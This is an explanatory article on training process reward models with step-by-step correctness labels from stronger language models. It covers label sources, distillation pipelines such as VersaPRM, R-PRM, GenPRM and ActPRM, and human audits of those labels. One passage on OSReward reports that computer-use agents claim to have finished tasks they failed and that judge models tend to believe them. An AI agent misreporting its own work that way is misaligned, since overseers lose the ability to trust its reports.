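# Training process reward models on step labels from stronger language models: what transfers and what does not

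## Process reward models and the sources of their step labels

A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores each step of a language model's reasoning for correctness. Developers use PRMs, mostly in mathematics, to pick the best of several solutions and to reward a language model during training. A PRM is usually a language model itself, fine-tuned on solutions in which every step is labeled right or wrong. These step labels are expensive when people make them, so developers often get them from a language model more capable than the one that wrote the solutions.

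### Scoring answers and scoring steps

The model that writes the solutions is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a mapping from the problem and the steps so far to the next step. Most developers split solutions into steps at line breaks, so what counts as one step depends partly on layout. Some models start a new line after every clause, while others put several moves in one paragraph. For *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of reasoning errors, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model re-split each solution into logically complete steps before human experts marked it.

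An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. Its training labels take almost no effort to produce, because software can compare the final answer with a known correct answer. But a policy can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and labels based on the final answer still mark that solution as good. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the ProcessBench experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH).

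A PRM gives a score to every step. In the notation of Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the score of step t is

rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ))

where x is the problem, s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, f is the network's raw output and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Each training step has a label yₜ, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

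L = −Σₜ [ yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

Each step adds a penalty that is small when the PRM's score agrees with the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite label.

### A worked solution and its first error

Take the problem "If 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, what is 2x?" and suppose a policy writes five steps.

| Step | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expand the bracket: 3x − 6 = 2x + 5. | correct (1) |
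| 2 | Subtract 2x from both sides: x − 6 = 5. | correct (1) |
| 3 | Move the 6 to the right: x = 5 − 6. | wrong (0) |
| 4 | So x = −1. | none |
| 5 | So 2x = −2. | none |

The 6 should have changed sign on its way across. In fact x is 11, and the reference answer is 22. The first-error label of this solution is 3, the position of the earliest wrong step. (ProcessBench counts from zero and would record 2, with −1 for a solution without errors.)

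Steps 4 and 5 have no label because it is unclear what a label would mean there. Five minus six is −1, and twice −1 is −2, so the arithmetic is valid, but the statements about x are false. Either label could be defended, which is why Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also stop at the first wrong step, for two other reasons: it keeps the comparison with ORMs simple, and it limits the labelling work, since someone who judges a solution without an answer key has to find its first mistake anyway. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, delete the later steps from their training data to avoid confusing the model.

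Uesato and colleagues use another convention, labelling every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, so steps 4 and 5 would both get a 0. This convention is consistent, but its labels record whether the solution so far is sound rather than whether the individual step is right.

Suppose a PRM scores the first three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the first error is at step 3. With natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.8 − log 0.7, or about 0.69. The product 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, about 0.50, is the probability that the PRM assigns to the first error being at step 3. Minimising the cross-entropy up to the first error is therefore equivalent to maximising the probability of the correct first-error label, and Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) write the training objective in that form in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. If the labeller misses the error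 and marks step 3 as correct, the third term becomes −log 0.3, about 1.20, and training raises the score of an incorrect step.

A user needs a threshold to turn scores into a verdict. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the location of the error, and treats a solution with no such step as correct.

### Four sources of step labels

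The survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists human annotation, stronger language models and Monte Carlo simulation as ways to label reasoning steps. Formal checkers can also label them.

PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023, is the reference point for human step labels. It holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Uesato and colleagues had collected step labels on 1,560 solutions the year before. The PRM800K labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Because their time was scarce, for most of the project the team showed them solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Few groups have since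 paid for human labels on the scale of PRM800K. Even experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong.

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the labeller with repeated trials. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take a solution up to and including the step in question, have a language model continue it N times, and count the successes:

q = (number of continuations that reach the reference answer) / N

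The fraction q of continuations that succeed can serve directly as a soft label. A hard label marks the step correct if at least one continuation succeeds and wrong if none does. With N = 8 continuations per step, written by a seven-billion-parameter model, this method labelled roughly 440,000 solutions without human marking.

The fraction q estimates a step's potential to lead to the correct answer, which is how Wang and colleagues define the step's quality. This can differ from the step's correctness in both directions. Suppose that after step 3 of the algebra solution, seven continuations keep x = −1, while the eighth goes back, corrects the sign and reaches 22. Then q is 0.125 and the hard label is "correct", although the step is false. On a difficult problem, a correct first step can get a 0 because the model never reaches the right answer from there. The label also depends on which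 model writes the continuations, an objection Zheng and colleagues raise, so it may be a poor fit for scoring another model's solutions. Zhang and colleagues draw the distinction in reinforcement learning terms. They call a model that predicts eventual success a value model and say a PRM should judge the current step. On their view, Monte Carlo labels train something closer to a value model, even though it is called a PRM.

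A stronger language model can read the problem and the solution and mark which steps are wrong, much as a human labeller would. Lightman and colleagues did a version of this because human labels were too expensive for all their experiments. Their large PRM, built on GPT-4, labelled steps for small models that had received about 200 times less pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues prompted a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check each step of 860,000 solutions. The practice has spread outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses labels from QwQ-32B to train a PRM for systems that search for documents before they answer. These labels address the correctness of the step itself and don't require a reference answer, but their accuracy depends on the annotator's judgment.

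Formal checkers such as Z3, Isabelle and Lean are programs that use fixed rules to decide whether a statement follows from others. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FoVer, a method that uses such checkers to label steps in problems already posed in formal notation. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs steps in ordinary language with lines of Lean, and this translation can introduce mistakes. In one of its examples, the mathematics of a step is sound, but the checker rejects the Lean line because it names a library lemma in a form that the installed version does not accept.

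### How researchers measure a PRM

Best-of-N is the older of the two common tests. The policy writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the tester checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. Each solution needs a single score, so Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. With N = 1,860, the PRM trained on PRM800K selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems.

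Best-of-N is popular because it needs no step labels, but like an ORM, it counts a solution with a right answer and bad reasoning as a success. It can also leave little room to tell PRMs apart. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with N = 8, a majority vote was right 66.2% of the time and a perfect selector would have been right 74.7% of the time, which left a useful range of only 8.5 points.

The same tests show slight signs of the value-model problem. For a PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with hard Monte Carlo labels, the score of the last step alone selected solutions better (66.7%) than the product of all scores (65.9%) or the lowest score (64.1%). For a PRM trained on human labels, the last step's score was the worst of the three. This is expected if Monte Carlo scores forecast the outcome, because the forecast at the final step is based on the whole solution. However, the differences are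 small and would not be enough evidence on their own.

ProcessBench tests error-finding directly. It contains 3,400 solutions from four sets of problems, and for each one human experts have marked the first error or the absence of any. A model gets two accuracies. On flawed solutions it has to name the exact step where the first error occurs, and on flawless ones it has to find nothing wrong. The headline figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

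F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted as a judge on the Omni-MATH problems, was right on 36.6% of flawed solutions and 90.9% of flawless ones. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two figures, is 52.2, whereas their ordinary average is 63.8. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a model that approved every solution would score zero despite being right on all the flawless ones.

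Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. The best PRM that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024 averaged 56.5 over the four sets. In September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reported 85.2 for a PRM with only four billion parameters.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 52.2, also labelled the 860,000 solutions used to train a PRM. On olympiad-level problems, it located the first error in little more than a third of the flawed solutions.

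### Distillation, and what a student copies

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The idea goes back to work on model compression in 2006, and *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave it its name and standard form. In that paper, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, called soft targets, which contain more information than the top answer alone. For example, if the teacher classifies a picture as a BMW but gives "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, the student can learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets.

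Step labels from a stronger model usually record only whether a step is right or wrong, not how sure the annotator was. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM as a labeller, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave the label "wrong" a probability above 20%, so steps at 21% and 99% reached the small model with the same label. The student has to work out from such labels what distinguishes a wrong step from a right one.

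The alternative is to train the student on the annotator's written verification, the explanation that leads up to the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues print an example by the model QwQ-32B-Preview, which reviews a solution that uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The model substitutes θ = 30°, finds that the two sides have opposite signs, and concludes that the first error is in that step. A student trained on such texts learns to write a similar check before it scores. The survey by Zheng and colleagues classes the result as a generative PRM, whereas a discriminative PRM outputs only a number. A generative PRM's score is often the probability of the word "yes" relative to "no" at the end of the critique. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains its PRMs in this way, on synthetic verifications. The student learns the annotator's method of checking as well as its conclusions, and presumably also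 its bad arguments.

None of this determines how good the student can become. Hinton and colleagues found that a student improves significantly when it also trains on correct labels, where these are known, so it need not learn only from the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes that a student can outperform its teacher when the two share the same architecture.

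Researchers who work on other label sources tend to view labels from stronger models less favourably. Kamoi and colleagues write in the FoVer paper that labelling errors with stronger models "results in merely distilling the capabilities of stronger LLMs". *SCAN* (2025), which cleans up Monte Carlo labels, likewise says that the approach "essentially distills the error-detection ability of large models" into smaller PRMs. Both remarks come from reviews of related work and are not supported by experiments. Training a PRM on a stronger model's labels is distillation by definition, but "merely" adds a claim that could be false, namely that the student finds no errors its annotator would have missed and inherits the annotator's mistakes along with its skill.

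## How a stronger model labels a weaker model's steps

The developer starts with questions that have known answers, samples solutions from the policy, splits them into steps, asks the annotator for the first error, cuts each solution there and trains the PRM on what remains. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of one such pipeline. Its PRM covers 14 college subjects, including law, chemistry and history, because PRMs trained only on mathematics helped little in subjects far from it.

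### From questions to a trained student

Zeng and colleagues took up to 500 questions per subject from MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice problems, for a total of 5,750. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, write 16 solutions to each question at a temperature of 0.8, which is random enough for the solutions to differ and for some to be wrong. They then removed solutions that were longer than 2,048 tokens (word fragments) or had no readable answer, which left 84,098 of the original 92,000.

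The prompt gave the policy five worked examples to copy, each with a blank line between steps and a last line stating the chosen option, so that software could split its solutions at the blank lines. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, instead start the policy's reply with "Step 1:" so that the policy numbers its own steps and the split doesn't depend on blank lines.

The annotator was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, almost nine times the size of the policy. It received the question, the reference answer and the solution, with each step in numbered tags. It reasoned through the steps before giving a verdict. The prompt defined three grades, modelled on the positive, neutral and negative marks of PRM800K.

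| Grade | Steps that qualify |
|---|---|
| GOOD | Correct, easy to verify, consistent with earlier steps and heading in a reasonable direction |
| OK | Correct and verifiable, but redundant or of little help |
| BAD | Incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic or leading to a dead end |

The BAD label covers more than incorrect steps. Under these definitions, a true statement that would take a long calculation to confirm is also BAD. The grades overlap too, because a GOOD step may follow a sensible approach that ultimately fails, but a step that leads to a dead end is BAD. A student model trained on such labels learns some mixture of correctness, clarity and usefulness that a single score cannot separate.

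The reference answer makes the annotator's task easier. If the final answer is wrong, the solution must contain a mistake, and the annotator only has to find it. When Zeng and colleagues removed both the reference answer and the definitions of the grades, the labels became much worse, but that test can't show which of the two mattered more. Showing the answer could also do harm, because an annotator that knows the final answer is correct may look less carefully for a faulty step. The student never sees the reference answer, so it has to give the same labels with less information.

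The annotator ends its output with one number, the position of the earliest BAD step, in the same notation as ProcessBench. Software then labels every earlier step correct, whether the annotator rated it GOOD or OK, labels the BAD step wrong, and deletes the steps after it. For the algebra solution in the previous section, accurate labelling would leave three of the five steps.

The 84,098 solutions divided fairly evenly into 47,163 with an error and 36,935 without. But about 90% of the labelled steps (440,217 of 487,380) were correct, because each flawed solution supplies exactly one wrong step, however long it is. A student that approved every step would therefore be right about 90% of the time.

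Developers can balance the classes by choosing which solutions to keep, giving wrong steps more weight in the loss, or manufacturing more errors. Zhao and colleagues take the first approach, sampling up to 2,048 attempts per problem to get enough right and wrong ones and dropping the problem if either kind is missing. Zeng and colleagues kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss but tried adding manufactured errors. They had the 70B model rewrite steps in correct solutions to introduce errors such as a false assumption or a contradiction of an earlier step. This produced 73,829 additional wrong steps, more than the policy had made by itself, but training on them brought no significant improvement. Inserted errors may differ from the ones a policy makes when solving problems.

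To train the student, the team placed a marker of four line breaks after each step. At each marker, the student compares its raw outputs for "+" and "−", and the loss covers only these positions. The team made one pass through the data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. Training all the weights gave worse results, possibly because the team chose poor settings.

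The student trained on the human labels in PRM800K before it trained on the 70B model's labels, so the finished PRM combines both sources. A version that started from plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse in mathematics but about as well in other subjects, which suggests that the human labels helped mainly in mathematics.

### Long reasoning that corrects itself

Cutting solutions off at the first error works well when they are short, because a policy rarely recovers from a mistake in a short solution. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write much longer solutions and often go back to fix an error several steps after making it. Cutting these solutions off at the first error leaves no recoveries in the training data.

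*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer, one without errors and one with mistakes that were later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judged 98% of the error-free solutions correctly, but only 88% of those with corrected mistakes. The Math-Shepherd PRM judged 79% and 27% correctly, respectively.

Their own annotator labels every step, including those after the first error, using two additional rules. Error propagation means a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong, even if it adds no new one. Error cessation means a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct.

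In the algebra solution, steps 4 and 5 would be wrong by error propagation, because x = −1 and 2x = −2 both depend on the lost sign. Suppose the policy had added a sixth step in which it substituted −1 into the original equation, found −9 on one side and 3 on the other, and corrected the sign to get x = 11. That step would be correct by error cessation.

Yang and colleagues give a longer example, labeled by o1. The problem is to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed, given their distances and times. The policy took eleven steps, and the first four were correct.

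| Step | What the policy did | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Divided 4 by 2.5 to get Briana's speed and wrote 0.625 | 0 | The speed is 1.6 |
| 6 | Worked out the remaining speeds and put Carla second | 0 | Propagation |
| 7 | Reread the data and put Carla second again | 0 | Propagation |
| 8 | Rechecked Briana's speed, but divided 2.5 by 4 | 0 | Repeats the error |
| 9 | Noticed the slip, wrote 1.6 and put Briana second | 1 | Cessation |

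Steps 10 and 11 correctly confirm the result. First-error labelling would keep five of the eleven steps. The older convention of marking every step after the first mistake as wrong would give step 11 a 0, even though it states the right answer.

Step 6 gets a 0 under these rules because its ranking relies on the wrong speed for Briana, even though the step's own divisions are correct. The label indicates whether a reader can rely on the step's conclusion, so the annotator has to trace what each conclusion depends on, which is more work than finding a single error.

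The last step counts as correct if its answer matches the reference answer and wrong if it doesn't. Each solution therefore has one label that depends only on the outcome, and a policy can get a "correct" label there by luck.

Long solutions also need to be split into steps differently. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the policy wrote about 12,900 tokens per solution, and splitting at blank lines would have produced a large number of fragments. Yang and colleagues had a language model regroup about 2,000 long solutions into meaningful steps, then fine-tuned the policy on them so that it marked step boundaries itself. Its AIME solutions then averaged about 26 steps. Monte Carlo labelling takes a lot of compute at this length. When the team ran it for comparison, with eight continuations from each of nearly a million steps, it took about 23,000 GPU-hours.

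The labels after the first error seem to help mainly by providing more training data per solution. Yang and colleagues compared a PRM trained on the full labels with one trained on the same solutions cut at the first error, and with a third trained on the cut solutions plus enough new ones to match the original number of labels. With 64 candidates for each of 500 MATH problems, the full labels gave 79.2% correct answers and the cut solutions 78.0%. Adding new solutions raised the latter to 79.2%. On AIME 2024, the full labels gave 23.3%, the cut solutions 20.0% and the enlarged set 16.7%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the widest gap is two problems.

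### Training the student to write out its checks

Written verification gives the student reasons as well as verdicts, and developers have found different ways to check those reasons.

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the verdicts from people and only the reasons from a stronger model. The team gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct steps from PRM800K and had it write four analyses of each. An analysis reviews the earlier steps, explains what the current step is for, traces where its numbers come from, checks it for consistency and redoes the calculation, then ends with "yes" or "no" on whether the step is correct. The team kept only the analyses whose answer matched the human label, which left about 289,000 training examples.

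The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, learns to reproduce the whole text. If Q is the problem, s₁ to sᵢ are the steps so far and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the analysis and verdict, training minimises

L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | Q, s₁, …, sᵢ, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

This is the usual loss for training a language model to imitate text. The verdict is one word at the end, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the argument before it.

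A second round of training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse texts. Each of the about 269,000 pairs has one analysis whose verdict matches the human label and one whose verdict doesn't, and training raises the probability of the matching analysis relative to the other. After training, the student scores a step by generating ten analyses by default and averaging the probability of "yes" across them.

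An example from She and colleagues shows how writing out an assessment can help a PRM judge a step. The problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is no longer prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. The solution noted that 19 is prime but never reversed it, and moved on to 23. Two PRMs that output only a number scored the step about 23 at 0.99 and 0.86. The R-PRM student wrote that the solution had not properly checked the smaller primes, and scored the step at 0.05. The team chose this example, so it doesn't measure how well the method works.

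If analyses are filtered only by comparing their verdicts with human labels, one that reaches the right verdict by a bad argument passes, and the student then learns that argument. GenPRM adds a check on the argument. Its annotator is QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Qwen team at Alibaba. For each step, QwQ-32B writes an analysis and then a short Python program that tests the step's claim. The program is run, and QwQ-32B receives the output before giving its verdict, so it can revise its judgement if the output contradicts the analysis. A program can confirm a sum or a factorisation, but it is less useful for deciding whether a solution rests on a correct reading of the question.

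Zhao and colleagues also compare the verdicts with a second set of labels, which they get from Monte Carlo continuations in a modified form. They divide the success rate after a step by the success rate before it:

P = (success rate after the step) / (success rate before the step)

A step counts as correct if P, the success rate of continuations after the step divided by the rate before it, is at least 0.8. If 50% of continuations succeed before a step and 45% after it, P is 0.9 and the step passes. If only 30% succeed after it, P is 0.6 and the step fails, although the usual hard label would accept it. The team discarded every solution in which these labels and a language-model judge disagreed about any step. This removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 examples.

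The students learn to write the analysis and the program, and a computer runs the program whenever they judge a step. The GenPRM student with 7 billion parameters reached an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench with one attempt per step. A student trained on the same examples without the analyses and programs reached 60.0.

Most of that gain comes from the written reasoning. With a vote over eight attempts, the student scored 80.5 when it ran code and 79.3 when it stopped after the written analysis. QwQ-32B may not be the only source of that reasoning, because the students started from models already trained on the reasoning of another strong model, DeepSeek-R1.

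*GenPRM* (2025), the extended version, acknowledges that written verification makes a PRM slower and increases the computation it needs. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) presents the extra writing as an advantage, since a user can devote more computation to a check by making the student write for longer.

### Labelling only the uncertain solutions

Labeling steps with a reasoning model takes a lot of compute, and many of the labels only confirm what the student would have predicted anyway. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with active learning, in which a model helps to choose its training data. Its method, ActPRM, uses the student's uncertainty to decide which solutions need a label.

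The student is an ensemble, though a cheap one. It has a single network with many small output layers, called heads, each of which scores every step. The heads start from different random values, and a penalty on moving far from those values keeps them from becoming too similar. For each step, the method computes the mean of the heads' scores, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. A step is uncertain if

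max(μ, 1 − μ) < 0.95 or σ > 0.005

The first condition applies when the heads are unsure on average, and the second when they disagree. If a step has a mean score of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.002, the student is confident and the heads agree, so the step doesn't need a label. If the mean is 0.80, or if it is 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the step is uncertain.

A solution goes to the annotator if the student is uncertain about one of its steps and that step comes at or before the first error the student predicts. The student trains only on these solutions. In tests, using both conditions worked better than using either alone, and adding heads improved results up to about 32 heads.

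Duan and colleagues first tested ActPRM on 100,000 solutions, with QwQ-32B as the annotator. Training on all the labels gave an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench. ActPRM reached the same score with half the labels, 3.3 points higher than a student trained on the same number of randomly chosen solutions. By the end of the run, it had reached 68.0 with 62.5% of the labels.

They then applied the method to 1,061,763 new solutions and sent 563,030 of them (53%) to the annotator, although the paper's abstract gives the share retained as 60%. Some of the solutions came from a policy with 72 billion parameters, more than twice as many as QwQ-32B. A "stronger" annotator is better at finding errors, but it doesn't have to be the larger model.

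The saving depends on the student's heads disagreeing when its labels are likely to be wrong. If the heads all approve a type of faulty step, the solution will not go to the annotator and the mistake will stay uncorrected. The comparison with random selection shows that the method works well on average, but it doesn't test for these shared errors. Labelling a small random sample of the solutions on which the heads agree could reveal them.

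### Annotators in 2026

Developers have since moved to newer annotators and collect more than one number per step. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to judge candidate steps generated by much smaller Qwen3 models. The annotator receives the problem, the reasoning so far and one possible next step. It rates the step's validity (valid, minor issue or invalid) separately from its progress (substantial, moderate, minimal or harmful). It also gives an overall label (positive, neutral or negative), a confidence figure and a justification of two to four sentences.

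Rating validity separately is a cleaner design than using a single BAD grade for both false and unhelpful steps. The overall label still mixes the two, because a valid step that only repeats earlier reasoning can be labeled negative. A developer who wanted a PRM that scores correctness could train it on the validity rating alone. The method here instead uses the labels to find directions in the policy's internal activity that are associated with progress, then uses those directions to steer the policy as it writes. Two human reviewers both accepted 86.5% of a sample of 200 labels.

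The approach is also used for agents that operate computers. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains judges that look at an agent's screenshots, actions and stated reasoning and decide whether it completed its task. They judge the whole run, so they are closer to outcome reward models than to PRMs, but the labelling problem is much the same. Strong judges are accurate but expensive. Judging a benchmark of 1,019 runs once costs about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, and reinforcement learning can require millions of verdicts.

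Sun and colleagues had several strong models judge each training run and kept it only if the votes were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the runs passed. They built a training set of nearly 100,000 examples from more than 320,000 individual verdicts, and included the judge's written reasoning with each example. They then used this set to train student models with 9 and 35 billion parameters.

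Filtering labels by agreement between annotators removes the mistakes that only one of them makes, but not the ones they share. A large shared mistake in the same study was that the judges tended to believe an agent that said it had finished. Across all the models tested, they accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. The team's training recipe has a second stage aimed at this error, which suggests they did not expect filtering by agreement to be enough.

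### Access to annotators

Besides price, other restrictions limit who can use a strong annotator. OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its hosted reasoning models since it released o1 in 2024, and shows users a summary instead. The terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict using outputs to develop competing models. Researchers have also developed anti-distillation methods, which alter a model's reasoning text so that a student model learns less from it while the answers stay useful.

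Hidden or degraded reasoning is mainly a problem for developers who want written verification, because their student models train on the text itself. Developers who need only verdicts can do without the reasoning. The o1 labels for the runners problem give a score and a brief reason for each step, and a PRM with numerical output needs only the score. The GPT-5.6 prompt includes an instruction not to return lengthy hidden reasoning. A provider could degrade verdicts too, but this would make the product worse for every customer who wants a correct judgement.

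A step label is a model output, just as an essay is, so a provider's contractual limits on outputs apply to it too. Whether a PRM competes with the provider's models depends on the wording of the terms and on how the developer uses the PRM. Using it to check homework is easier to defend than using it to train a rival chatbot.

Open-weight annotators avoid most of these problems. VersaPRM, R-PRM, GenPRM and ActPRM all used Llama or Qwen models, which developers can run on their own hardware with the full reasoning visible. Licences vary, but QwQ-32B is released under Apache 2.0, which does not forbid training other models on the model's outputs. Open-weight annotators may be less accurate, however. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the best general-purpose open-weight judge judged 85.9% of the runs correctly, compared with 89.7% for the best closed one.

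## Audits of the labels against human judgment

The most direct way to judge an annotator is to have people check a sample of its labels. In the published audits, people checked either whole solutions or single steps, so an accuracy of 96% in one audit and 76% in another can describe labels of about the same quality.

### The VersaPRM audit

Zeng and colleagues drew 30 questions at random from their training data and checked three solutions to each. Their annotator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, had labeled one of the three correct throughout and marked an error in the other two. The team agreed with its labels on 25 of the 30 solutions labeled correct (83%) and 42 of the 60 marked as having an error (70%).

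The sample has two faulted solutions for every passed one, but the full dataset is more even, so the two rates have to be weighted by the size of each class:

(36,935 × 0.83 + 47,163 × 0.70) / 84,098 ≈ 0.76

The team gives the result as approximately 75%. With so few solutions, the standard error is

√(0.44² × 0.83 × 0.17 / 30 + 0.56² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 60) ≈ 0.045

where 0.44 and 0.56 are the shares of the two classes. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 67% to 85%. The true range is probably wider, because solutions to the same question tend to go wrong in similar ways. The design also leaves out any question whose 16 solutions all passed or all failed, so the sample lacks the easiest and hardest questions.

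If the audit's rates hold across the whole dataset, about 6,000 solutions have a missed error, and about 14,000 have a marked error that is a false alarm or in the wrong place. The second group matters more for training because only about a tenth of the steps are labeled "wrong", and if the audit is right, three in ten of those labels are mistaken. Some of these mistakes may come from the BAD grade, which also covers steps that are true but hard to verify.

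When the prompt left out the reference answer and the system prompt that defined the grades, agreement fell from 83% to 7% (two solutions) on the 30 solutions that the annotator had originally passed, and from 70% to 62% on the others. People had judged 25 of the 30 sound, so the annotator failed to pass at least 23 sound solutions with the simpler prompt.

Zeng and colleagues give no reason for removing both parts at once, and the test can't support their conclusion that each is important. Separating their effects would take two more runs on the same 90 solutions, one with only the definitions and one with only the answer. The result would matter to anyone labelling proofs, which have no reference answer to show. A third possible explanation is that deleting the system prompt removed the instruction to reply −1 if no step was bad. If the simpler prompt didn't repeat that instruction, the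 annotator may have named a step simply because it had no other way to reply.

### The o1 audit and its test set

Yang and colleagues had people check the individual step labels that three models gave to long, self-correcting solutions. They accepted 66.8% of the labels from GPT-4o, 72.6% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.3% of those from o1. The first reasoning model, o1, was therefore much better at this task than the two general-purpose models. All three models date from 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

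The reviewers had bachelor's or graduate degrees and had studied the annotator's instructions. For each step they saw the question, the reference answer, and the annotator's verdict and rationale, and they accepted a label only if both the verdict and the rationale were reasonable. A correct verdict with a bad rationale failed, which made the test stricter. But showing reviewers the rationale also made the test more lenient, because people are less likely to reject a verdict after reading a fluent argument for it. The 96.3% is therefore an acceptance rate, and people labelling the steps without help might have agreed with o1 less often.

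Sampling error is a minor concern here. The test set has 800 solutions, and solutions to its MATH problems averaged about 13 steps, so it has roughly 10,000 labels.

The same labels score much higher when accuracy is measured per step than per solution. If label errors are independent, an annotator that labels 96.3% of steps correctly gets all 13 steps of a solution right 61% of the time (0.963¹³). Solutions in VersaPRM's data have 5.8 labelled steps on average, so an accuracy of 76% per solution corresponds to about 95% per step. By this rough conversion, the two audits found labels of similar quality, although o1's labelling task was harder.

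Yang and colleagues also used the 800 solutions as the test set for the student they trained. They determined the test labels by combining o1's judgements with manual annotation. The example of training data in their paper includes o1's scores, so o1 appears to have labelled the training data too. The student may therefore be scored as correct when it repeats o1's mistakes.

The PRM's ordinary F1 on this set was 0.828, the harmonic mean of precision (85.0% of the steps it approved were correct) and recall (it approved 80.6% of the correct steps). This F1 treats correct steps as the positive class, so it favors lenient PRMs. Another PRM approved 99.4% of the correct steps with a precision of 61.3%, so at most 62% of the steps in the test set were correct. A PRM that approved every step could therefore have scored as high as 0.76. Two of the PRMs in the comparison scored 0.758.

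The more of o1's mistakes the reviewers missed, the more the 0.828 measures agreement with o1 rather than with human judgement. If o1 was wrong on 3.7% of steps, as the audit found, the student's true accuracy can be at most 3.7 points below its measured accuracy of roughly 80%. But the reviewers behind the 3.7% figure had read o1's arguments, which may have led them to miss errors. If o1 was really wrong on 10% of steps, the gap could be as large as 10 points.

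The comparison with other PRMs is more doubtful. If the test labels still contain a mistake by o1, a student that copies o1 gains credit on that step, while a PRM that judges it correctly loses credit. The student's F1 was 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the next-best PRM, and some of that lead could come from such steps. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it checks final answers against the reference. With 64 candidates for each of 500 MATH problems, the student picked a correct solution 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next-best PRM. This suggests that the student's advantage is real, though it doesn't confirm the size of the F1 gap.

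### An audit of GPT-5.6

The most recent audit also showed reviewers the annotator's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to rate candidate steps and had two computer science PhDs check 100 positive and 100 negative labels. One accepted 92% of the labels and the other 89%. Both accepted 86.5%, with a margin of error of about five points. That share was 88% for positive labels and 85% for negative ones.

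The labels also reflect progress, so a reviewer could reject one even if GPT-5.6 judged the mathematics correctly. The sample left out steps labeled neutral, which are presumably the hardest to classify. For 8% of the labels, one reviewer accepted the label and the other rejected it or was unsure.

### How well people agree with each other

The reliability of an audit depends on the accuracy of the people who carry it out. Zeng and colleagues compare their 75% with an accuracy of around 80% for PRM800K, the main set of human step labels. They take that estimate from a GitHub discussion thread, so it is weak evidence. But if a fifth of the human labels were wrong, even a perfect annotator would agree with them only 80% of the time. The margin of error in the VersaPRM audit also includes 80%.

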